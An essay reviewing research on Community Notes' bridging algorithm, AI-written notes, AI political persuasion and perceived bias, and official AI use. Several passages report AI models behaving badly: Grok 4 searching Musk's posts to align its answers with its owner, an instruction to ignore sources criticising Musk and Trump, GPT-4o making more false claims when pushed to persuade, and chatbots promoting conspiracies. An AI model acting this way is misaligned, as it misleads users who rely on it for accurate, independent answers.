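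Using curated evidence also shifts the political argument to who chooses the evidence. When DeVerna and colleagues let models search the web, nearly 99% of the outlets the models cited were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but the mix leaned left. A Republican could accept those ratings and still object to the selection. Someone who rejects PolitiFact will also reject an AI that accurately repeats its verdicts. Before a citizens' assembly on traffic, the parties could agree to include the hospital's injury records and the council's traffic counts in the briefing pack. Such an agreement is much harder to arrange for a chatbot that has to answer any question about national politics within a minute.

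## Does agreement across camps select accurate claims?

X also has a slower way of checking claims than Grok, called Community Notes, which it launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. This approach is called bridging, and Community Notes is the best-known example. Meta, which owns Facebook, initially built its own version on X's algorithm, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

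Bridging lets X avoid choosing whose fact-checkers to believe. But raters judge whether a note is helpful, and X can publish it without anyone verifying that it is true.

### How a note gets published

Each rater marks a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A statistical model then predicts every rating from four terms:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's general helpfulness. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The system estimates these positions from the ratings alone, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, by putting people who rate notes alike close together. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a study of 13 countries in which these positions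 matched a separate left–right scale.

The basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is at least 0.40, a threshold that *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses. Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of 0, and the raters in the two camps are at +1 and −1. Note X gets an average of 0.9 from 90 raters in one camp and 0.1 from 10 in the other, so 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.9 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0.1. Solving these gives an i_n of 0.3 and an f_n of 0.4. Note Y gets an average of 0.7 from both camps.

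| | Note X | Note Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating, camp at +1 | 0.9 (90 raters) | 0.7 |
| Average rating, camp at −1 | 0.1 (10 raters) | 0.7 |
| Raw mean | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Lean of the note, f_n | 0.4 | 0 |
| General helpfulness, i_n | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Published? | No | Yes |

An ordinary vote would put note X first. In this example, i_n is the midpoint of the two camps' averages minus μ, so ten dissenters count as much as ninety supporters, as they would under maximum equal approval. But the formula by itself doesn't quite require both camps to approve. A note that averages 1.0 in one camp and 0.3 in the other would have an i_n of 0.45 and pass.

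The real system is stricter than the example, which leaves out penalties that pull the estimates towards zero. These penalties are five times heavier on i_u and i_n than on f_u and f_n, so the model explains approval by shared viewpoint where it can and credits a note with general helpfulness only for the rest. Andreou and Sirivianos list further conditions in X's current rule, including a limit on how far a note may lean (f_n must be between −0.5 and 0.5), a minimum surplus of helpful ratings, and extra models for particular topics and groups. According to *Birdwatch* (2022), the original paper on the system, the designers cared more about keeping bad notes out than about publishing every good one.

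### How accurate are the notes?

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found that 97% of the notes examined were entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes for X's owner, but other researchers did the study. The result is very good for a subject that divides Americans, but to credit it to bridging, we would also need to know how accurate the rejected notes were. If 95% of those were accurate too, careful volunteers would deserve most of the credit and bridging very little.

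Experiments on crowds give better evidence about agreement itself. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which small, politically balanced crowds matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), liberals' and conservatives' average ratings of the same items correlated at 0.82 when people did no research, 0.88 when they searched for evidence and 0.90 when they reviewed it. It took about eight ordinary raters to match one journalist without research, but only three or four with evidence. Evidence moved the camps closer both to each other and to the journalists, as we would expect if it was correcting mistakes on both sides.

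Political bias doesn't necessarily make raters worse at spotting false posts, and people with no interest in politics might never flag any. *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* combines a survey with data from Community Notes and finds that people flag false posts from the other side most often. The more politically motivated users flagged more posts and showed more bias, but they were at least as good at telling false posts from true ones. Suppose a casual user flags 5% of the other side's false posts and 2% of its true ones, while a keen partisan flags 30% and 10%. The partisan wrongly flags five times as many true posts, but the gap between the two rates is 20 percentage points, compared with 3 for the casual user.

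Martel and colleagues argue that partisan biases roughly cancel out in a balanced crowd because each camp is too quick to flag the other's posts, as reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*. Errors cancel only when they run in opposite directions, so mistakes that both camps share remain.

Bridging also gives some evidence on whether fact-checkers rate Republican posts false more often because of their own politics. Marginal Revolution's *The objectivity of Community Notes?* (2025) quotes a study that used cross-camp agreement to identify misleading posts and flagged 2.3 times as many by Republicans as by Democrats. Left-leaning raters could not easily have produced this result without some support from the right. The researchers conclude that rater bias can't explain the asymmetry, but the choice of which posts receive notes might explain part of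 it. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes fall on their author's own side, compared with 50% expected by chance. If more of the active note writers were on the left, more Republican posts would receive notes that could then win cross-camp agreement.

*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) summarises research in which people across the political spectrum generally found community notes more trustworthy than labels from a third-party fact-checker. Some of that advantage probably comes from the explanation in the note, since Miller and colleagues describe this research as comparing notes written for a specific post with generic misinformation flags. A professional could write a specific note too. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the notes also frequently rely on professional fact-checkers. A reader who rejects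 a fact-checking organisation may therefore accept its findings when volunteers pass them on. This is useful for cross-partisan trust, but notes can't fully replace the professionals because they rely on their work.

### Accurate notes that never appear

X publishes few of the notes people write. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings each and found that X had published 10.85% of them. The share depended heavily on the topic.

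| Topic | Notes published |
| --- | --- |
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

The words most typical of published notes that appealed to both camps were "scam", "ethereum", "giveaway" and "airdrop". Few voters of either party want to defend a fake cryptocurrency offer. These figures don't give the share of accurate notes that are never published, because the unpublished ones include bad notes and notes on posts that didn't need one. But note writers are unlikely to be four times as accurate about scams as about immigration.

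A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral election shows how an accurate note can fail. The rumour claimed that one candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received none of the 24,000 votes in an update to the count. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, points out that the county's records were public, independent logs agreed with them, and the local US attorney, whom she calls "MAGA-aligned", had examined the records and called the claim false. Raters still reached no consensus on the note. The newsletter Agents of Influence argues that bridging works very well for "claims with no partisan constituency", such as miracle cures and out-of-context videos, but fails when one faction wants to believe the falsehood. A vote count is about as checkable as a political claim can be, so checkable evidence doesn't guarantee agreement. Someone who saw only the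 label "no consensus" would have thought there was too little evidence.

People also divide into camps other than left and right. When Andreou and Sirivianos let the model place people on two lines instead of one, it predicted ratings noticeably better, while a third line added almost nothing. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little left-right disagreement, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but 11.7% of those that caused the most. So a note on vaccines can satisfy both Democrats and Republicans but go unpublished because people who trust health agencies disagree about it with those who don't.

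This interpretation of the second line is plausible, but the main evidence for it is which topics fall at the far end, mostly COVID-19 and Ukraine. The notes that failed also scored low on general helpfulness in the two-line model, so switching to that model would not be enough to get them published. X would have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides or only one, and requiring both would lead it to publish even fewer notes about vaccines.

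Some accurate notes fail regardless of how raters judge them, because X never displays a note confirming that a post is true. Wack and Warren found that volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on posts that users had asked Grok about. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than notes calling posts misleading (61% of ratings compared with 50%). Community Notes therefore cannot publicly confirm a camp's accurate claim when it comes under attack, however widely the other camp agrees.

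Agreement also takes time. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% of posts ended up with a displayed note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about 50%, while one attached after about 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%. A falsehood that one camp defends may reach most of its audience before the other camp can get a note displayed.

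### Notes written by AI

AI can shorten the delay by writing notes sooner. Supernotes, a 2025 system, uses AI to combine several proposed notes on a post into one that more people might accept. Its developers tested it off the platform with recruited participants. In September 2025, X began letting outside developers run AI writers that propose notes on live posts, though human volunteers still do all the rating.

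AI now writes most of the notes that X publishes. Miller and colleagues report that X's own Community Writer alone produced 52% of published notes in June 2026, from 41% of the proposals and only 22% of the ratings. By September 2026, X was publishing 86% more notes per day than before AI writers arrived. Much of this is new coverage, since 42% of the posts with a published note had no human proposal.

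The Community Writer is optimized for approval at every step. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok that X's team trained on what people had previously found helpful. Other models predict whether raters will accept a draft, and another deletes a note after as few as three ratings if it seems likely to fail. X also lets AI writers submit more notes as their net success rate rises, up to 50 a day at 10% and 500 a day at 20%. There are some checks on substance, such as comparing screenshots of a post with screenshots of the sources. But Miller and colleagues measure success by publication, views and ratings, and do not report how many of the AI's notes are true.

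In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. They used 108,169 ratings from raters who could see which notes came from AI. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes got a slightly higher average helpfulness score (0.21 against 0.18), though they were not significantly more likely to reach the threshold for publication.

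Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better across the political spectrum, but in their statistical model the AI's advantage on the scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 with neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 with right-leaning ones. The advantage was also smaller among people with more extreme views. A note writer like this would probably win over moderates more easily than the people who most distrust fact-checks.

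Raters can attach reasons to their ratings, and these help to separate neutrality from accuracy.

| Reason given by raters | AI notes | Human notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Positive reasons are shares of the ratings that were at least somewhat helpful, and negative reasons are shares of those that were at most somewhat helpful. The AI's notes seemed less biased and better sourced, but critical raters called them incorrect about as often as human notes (the difference is not significant). Raters can misjudge whether a note is incorrect. The AI's sources had somewhat better ratings for factual reporting (3.5 against 3.2 out of 5), although many of the links went to unrated sites. The extra "not needed" ratings often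 came from the AI treating jokes or opinions as factual claims.

Relying on a few AI writers also concentrates power. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts, and the news site Indicator reported in May 2026 that eight of them wrote half of the notes. The number of independent writers is smaller still, because the Community Writer runs several accounts. Indicator worries that the choice of topics and languages now reflects how a few people have set up their bots. Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, replied that people clearly value the AI's notes. Their ratings support this, but his reply doesn't address the concern about topics.

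### When approval is evidence of truth

Approval from both camps can be strong or weak evidence that a note is accurate, depending on why each camp approves. Suppose half of all proposed notes are accurate, and a camp normally approves 80% of accurate notes and 30% of inaccurate ones. X publishes a note only if both camps approve. The table compares four situations.

| | Accurate notes published | Inaccurate notes published | Published notes that are accurate | Rejected notes that are accurate |
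| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The camps judge independently | 64% | 9% | 88% | 28% |
| Camp B copies camp A | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Each camp approves 80% of notes, true or false | 64% | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| Camp B approves only 10% of accurate notes and 2% of inaccurate ones | 8% | 0.6% | 93% | 48% |

Approval by both camps is good evidence that a note is accurate if the camps make their mistakes independently. It is no evidence if both would have approved the note whether or not it was accurate, because it is polite, vague or flattering to everyone. The last row resembles the Los Angeles rumour. When one camp resists a whole subject, the few notes that pass are very reliable, but 92% of the accurate ones never appear, and rejection is almost no evidence of whether a note is true. A public body could reasonably treat a published note as a good sign, but it should not take "no consensus"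 as a sign that the facts are in doubt.

X's incentives may have made raters less independent. In September 2022 it began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched the eventual verdict, and newcomers had to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues followed 1,202 people who were active before and after the change. The correlation between people's ratings and how closely their viewpoints matched the notes' fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 42% to 36%, and controversial topics attracted relatively fewer notes.

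Alimohammadi and colleagues think people in the minority began guessing what the majority would say. The first result would look the same if people had become fairer, and Elon Musk's purchase of the platform that October could also have changed behaviour. But the retreat from controversial topics fits their explanation better. They propose giving more weight to contributors whose ratings are consistent, even if they often disagree with the majority. In their tests, this method predicted ratings better than X's, though a method can predict ratings well without identifying which claims are true.

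AI writers could also weaken the evidence by wording notes better. If better wording raised each camp's approval from 80% to 90% for accurate notes and from 30% to 50% for inaccurate ones, X would publish more of both, and the accurate share of published notes would fall from 88% to 76%. A more careful writer could offset this by proposing fewer inaccurate notes. Notes and chatbots are also becoming less useful as checks on each other, because Grok now helps write many notes. Even in Li and Bakker's sample of human notes, 2.6% cited Grok as a source.

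Researchers could measure how much bridging improves accuracy, because X makes the notes and ratings public. They would draw random samples of published and rejected notes about claims that later events or official records had settled, and check the notes' accuracy without seeing the ratings. If the published notes were much more accurate than the rejected ones on the same topics, cross-camp approval would be part of the reason. Comparing AI-written with human-written notes in the same samples would show whether training an AI to win approval has made its notes more accurate.

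## How much does AI persuasion depend on seeming neutral?

A community note is a few lines of text, but a chatbot can keep answering a reader's objections. Such conversations change many people's minds. If they work only because people think the AI is neutral, a politician could make them ineffective by calling it biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* and found that a warning of bias reduced the persuasive effect by about a quarter.

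### A warning before the conversation

In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked Americans about six beliefs that contradict the consensus among academic economists, including that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The 2,144 people in the final sample each held at least one of these beliefs and discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without fabricating evidence.

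Before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens, chosen at random. One was blank, and another was a general notice that AI can be biased despite its developers' efforts. The other two warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the person opposed. The stronger warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him. Republicans read that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and saw him with Trump. The facts about Altman were true in both versions, so critics in either party could cite real facts against ChatGPT.

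| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | 1.20 | – |
| Warning about training data | 0.93 | 23% |
| Same warning plus facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

With the stronger warning, the share of people who dropped the belief entirely or adopted the economists' view also fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general notice made almost no difference. People seem to discount an AI's arguments much more when told it favours their opponents than when told it is imperfect.

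Still, people who had just read that ChatGPT leaned against their party moved more than 70% as far as people who had read nothing. The true loss of persuasion may be somewhat larger than 28%, for two reasons. First, at least a fifth of participants could not correctly recall what the screen had told them, so the average includes people who hadn't taken in the warning. Second, everyone began with at least moderate belief, and people who give a high answer once tend to give a lower one the next time. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, so its results include any such drop. If that drop accounted for 0.2 points of the fall in every group, ChatGPT's real effect would be 1.00 points without a warning and 0.66 with the stronger one, a loss of 34%.

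Moving towards the economists' view also does not always make a belief more accurate. One of the six beliefs, that the federal government should cut spending in hard times as a household does, is partly about what people want from government.

The warnings did not affect one party significantly more than the other, or strong partisans more than weak ones. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. The warnings made both parties more suspicious and left no significant gap between them. This suggests that Democrats, despite their greater initial trust in ChatGPT's neutrality, would still become suspicious if told it was biased against them.

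People who read the stronger warning wrote more in the conversation than the others, argued back more, and were no more dismissive. But afterwards they were less willing to use AI to challenge their views again (by 0.20 standard deviations) and less supportive of politicians using it to learn about policy (by 0.24). Over time this could do more harm than the 28%, because chatbots can't correct the views of people who don't use them.

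### Do people think machines are impartial?

A chatbot has no vote, career or friends to please, so people may assume it is objective. Communication researchers call this assumption the machine heuristic. They often test for it by giving people the same text, such as a news story, labeled as the work of either a machine or a human, so any difference in ratings must come from the label.

In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a person. If the machine heuristic explained AI persuasion, chatbots would have been much less persuasive to people who took them for humans. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* explains that a machine might seem less judgmental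 than a human expert, but people might also find an argument more credible when it comes from a human.

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes other experiments, by Lu and Tormala, in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought an AI had written the message. In one of the experiments, they also felt less animosity towards the other side.

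AI persuasion could have little to do with seeming neutral. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a human, but a language model wrote all the replies. People argued less with the supposed AI and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

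Tomaino's explanation fits the bias warning results well. On this account, people who expect an AI to be impartial or stubborn don't contest its arguments, and a warning that it works for the other side gives them a reason to start arguing again. The two studies differ in many ways, so this link is only plausible. But if it is right, AI persuades people partly because they don't bother to object, which is a poor reason to be convinced.

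Labels can also bias people against AI. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people trusted comments labelled as human-written more than comments labelled as AI-written, and familiarity with AI did not remove this bias. In the earlier experiment on health conspiracy theories, people also rated a partner labelled as AI as less neutral. The machine heuristic may influence some people on some tasks, but it's too unreliable to explain why chatbots persuade so many people.

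In *Artificial Influence?*, Goel, Bergeron and colleagues (2025) studied beliefs about neutrality more directly, among 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. They measured how neutral people thought AI was but did not try to change that perception. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that this leaves other explanations open. People who consider AI neutral may also use it more or hold their political views less firmly, and either could make them easier to persuade. The randomly assigned warnings avoid this problem.

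Trust in the source seems to matter whether or not the source is a machine. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) compared a chatbot, human persuaders who could earn a bonus, and a plain list of arguments, all meant to move Americans towards the middle on immigration. Each reduced polarisation by about 10 percentage points. People changed their opinions more when they felt they had learned something, especially if they trusted the source, though these are only correlations.

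In an earlier experiment on American support for Ukraine, Walter's chatbot reduced polarisation by about 20 points compared with a "neutral" chatbot. That comparison probably overstates the persuasive chatbot's effect, because the neutral one was told to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions. Walter also defined the moderate position as keeping support at its current level. All the arguments had passed a fact-check, but that doesn't make the moderate position correct.

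### Chatbots that declare a party

An AI could also openly take a side. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one of the parties. The chatbot either agreed or disagreed with the participant, so there were four combinations of party and stance. The table compares the other three with the most comfortable one, a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed.

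| Chatbot | Preference for own party over the other | Perceived gap between the parties on the issue | Trust in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −4.6 | −0.50 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −9.6 | −0.45 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | No reliable change reported | −0.26 |

The first two columns are points on scales where people started at about 47 and 50. Chatbots that defied expectations reduced polarisation. When a chatbot from the other party agreed with people, they became warmer towards that party, while disagreement from a chatbot on their own side mostly made them cooler towards their own party. A public body would presumably prefer the first effect, which was also more dependable, since Republicans showed no significant benefit from a Republican chatbot that disagreed with them. The apparent benefit of a chatbot from the other party that disagreed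 with people disappeared when the researchers looked only at those who had understood which position it took.

Most of the effects were gone after a month, and the conversations didn't change people's own positions on the issue. The theory of biased advisers predicts that a Republican should take criticism of a Republican policy more seriously from a fellow Republican, but the results showed no sign of this. Four short exchanges may have been too few, or people may have doubted that a chatbot could belong to a party.

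The fall in trust is a reason for caution about using such chatbots in public, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Even a chatbot whose disagreement was in line with its party label lost some trust, so part of the fall seems to come from disagreement itself. The larger falls came when the chatbot's party and opinion didn't match. But every group talked to a chatbot, and the one in the comparison group shared participants' party and opinion. Flattery may have raised trust in that group, in which case the other chatbots reduced trust by less than the measured difference.

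### More persuasive and less accurate

DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed their chatbot to tell the truth. Developers and campaigners could instruct an AI differently, and its persuasiveness and accuracy can then move in opposite directions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, then assessed 466,769 of the models' claims.

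The best way to persuade people was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Models instructed to do this were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions.

| Change to the model | Persuasion (percentage points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
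| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking the reply that another model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims probably appear because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of well-supported ones. If so, developers might be able to recover much of the lost accuracy without making the model less persuasive, for example by checking each claim before the model uses it.

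A typical conversation in the study contained 5.6 factual claims, 16% of them inaccurate. With the most persuasive combination of model, tuning and instructions, it contained 22.1, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is about 6.6 false claims instead of 0.9, but also 15.5 true ones instead of 4.7, so someone could leave such a conversation both better informed and more misled.

People are not very good at telling a persuader's true claims from its false ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising small donations for Save the Children. The number of claims a persuader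 made predicted the size of the effect better than the number of accurate claims did, but this comparison rests on only 13 groups of conversations, so the difference could be partly chance. More worryingly, the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

The researchers never told participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI's advantage therefore didn't depend on being labelled as an impartial machine, although many participants may have guessed it was an AI, since it typically produced about 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, which suggests that its advantage came mainly from volume.

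In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that conversations with an AI could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and many people took this as a sign that facts work when presented patiently. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also increase such beliefs. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially. People who had talked to the AI promoting the conspiracy found it more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI afterwards.

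This result is strong evidence against measuring an AI's quality by how far people trust it. Some findings did favour the truth, however. Large changes of belief were more common when the AI argued against the conspiracy, and a later correction could undo the harm. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards depend on the developer or operator, and users can't tell from the conversation whether they are in place.

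### Eight weeks of hidden argument

If people lower their guard with an AI that seems neutral, an AI that hides its purpose should be especially dangerous. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

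Eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a long political argument. The finding is reassuring about ordinary use, but hidden arguments may still be persuasive when people hear them. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, which may not have happened often, whereas everyone in the third group was assigned a conversation about it.

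*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's opinions when instructed to argue for a side, but the same models had no detectable effect when they only provided information. A small, unintended slant in an assistant's everyday answers may therefore matter less than what a campaign could do by instructing it to persuade.

The open conversation also suggests that seeming neutral between the parties matters more than seeming neutral about the answer. ChatGPT argued hard for one answer and still persuaded people who disagreed, keeping most of its effect even after the warnings. A chatbot loses influence when people suspect it of arguing for the other party. A citizens' assembly could therefore let an AI say plainly that a claim is wrong without expecting everyone who believed it to stop listening.

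The effects of even open persuasion fade over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their 2026 study after five to ten months, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the study did not test this.

### Distrust as protection and as a barrier

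Whether distrust is good for people depends on whether the AI is persuading or manipulating them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. Distrust is useful against manipulation, but a person who can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones will usually have to distrust both.

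Suppose someone has ten political conversations with AI, each of which would move a belief by 10 points. If eight are accurate and two are misleading, the person would end up 60 points closer to the truth. A general distrust that weakens the effect of every conversation by 28% would reduce this gain to about 43 points. If only three were accurate, the person would end up 40 points further from the truth, and the same distrust would reduce this to about 29. Distrusting only the misleading conversations would help in both cases, but the person would need some way to recognise them.

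Distrusting AI may not protect people from being misled by it. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, two experiments with 1,223 people tested a warning designed to lower trust in AI-generated information. The warning lowered trust but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. The article misled people whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Teaching people how AI works may do more, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some success. Such lessons also need testing with accurate arguments, because a lesson that made people resist every argument from an AI would make them resist corrections too.

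Current evidence better supports the view that distrust is a barrier. DiGiuseppe and Robison showed that an accusation of bias weakens corrections from a truthful AI, and nobody has shown that the same accusation would weaken a dishonest AI more than a truthful one. An experiment could settle this by warning half the participants about bias, then randomly assigning all of them to a truthful or a misleading chatbot. I expect the warning to help most when it identifies something specific to look for, such as claims without a source.

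Accusations also rarely reach both parties' supporters equally. Suppose both groups are equally wrong about rent control, and one party's leaders tell their supporters that ChatGPT works for the other side. Based on the experiment's averages, the supporters who heard the accusation would move 0.86 points towards the economists' view, while the other party's supporters would move 1.20 points. Both groups would be better informed, but a gap of 0.34 points would open between them.

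## What would let rival parties accept AI in official oversight?

A governing party has a motive to call an AI tool biased when its results point to government failings, and the opposition has the same motive when they point to none. Officials also choose, buy and instruct these tools, so accepting the results means trusting people from the other party as well as the software.

### What officials use AI for now

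Much official use of AI so far is office work that the public hardly sees. In Washington State, reporters found through public records that city staff had used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), Snohomish County, in the same state, has licence-plate cameras, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a tool called Cora, which helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Some residents who saw the county's list were surprised that the county already used so much AI. Humans still answer the emergency calls, but one resident said that in an emergency you would want to trust a human mind.

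Sorting public comments is closer to oversight, because the summary can become the official record of what people objected to. California's online programme Engaged California has used AI to sort residents' views on rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. Weinberg warns that such tools tend to lose uncommon views and to adopt the framing of the majority language. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan raised worries about one immigrant neighbourhood, a tool that lost all 200 but classified the rest correctly would still be 98% accurate. Public bodies mostly don't show people how the AI classified their comments or let them correct mistakes, so such errors can easily go unnoticed.

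Agencies can also use AI to judge companies' bids for government contracts. As of October 2026, no federal purchasing rule governed how they do this, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). If a losing bidder sued, the judge might have no record of what the AI had contributed.

The experimental evidence on public acceptance is mostly indirect. Warning people that ChatGPT favoured the other party made them less supportive of politicians using AI to learn about policy, and Germans had lower expectations of a deliberation when AI helped to run it. Official decisions differ from both of these uses because they create winners and losers. A better experiment would describe one ruling on a benefit claim and tell people, at random, that it was made by a human official, an AI chosen by a Republican administration, or the same AI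 chosen by a Democratic one. If people judge an official AI by who controls it, the gap in acceptance between Republicans and Democrats should reverse depending on which party's administration chose the AI.

### Who can change the answers

People have good reason to judge an AI by who controls it, because whoever writes a model's instructions can change its answers overnight, and most users would never know. The best-documented cases involve Grok, because xAI publishes Grok's instructions and Elon Musk complains publicly about its answers.

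In February 2025, Grok had an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users spotted it in the visible instructions, and xAI reversed it. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an xAI cofounder blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. In another case, Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok then named low fertility rates instead, which matched Musk's own views (WUSF, 2025).

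The New York Times measured the overall effect by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different instructions xAI had used over time. By 11 July 2025, the answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but left on about a third, mostly on social issues, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). Musk's control was therefore far from complete. Grok's business version, which lacked these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This suggests that the instructions caused much of the slant in the public version.

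One of the changed answers shows why checking facts one at a time isn't enough. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be more deadly. In July, when the Times asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. Deaths and incidents are different measures, so both statements could be true. An auditor would have to ask why the model had switched measures.

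Grok 4 also searched for Musk's posts before answering some controversial questions. According to xAI, when someone asked what the model "thought", it inferred that it should align with the company or its owner. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI added its July 2025 instruction about independent analysis to stop this. If xAI's explanation is right, Musk influenced the answers even though nobody had told the model to follow his views, and reading the earlier instructions would not have revealed his influence.

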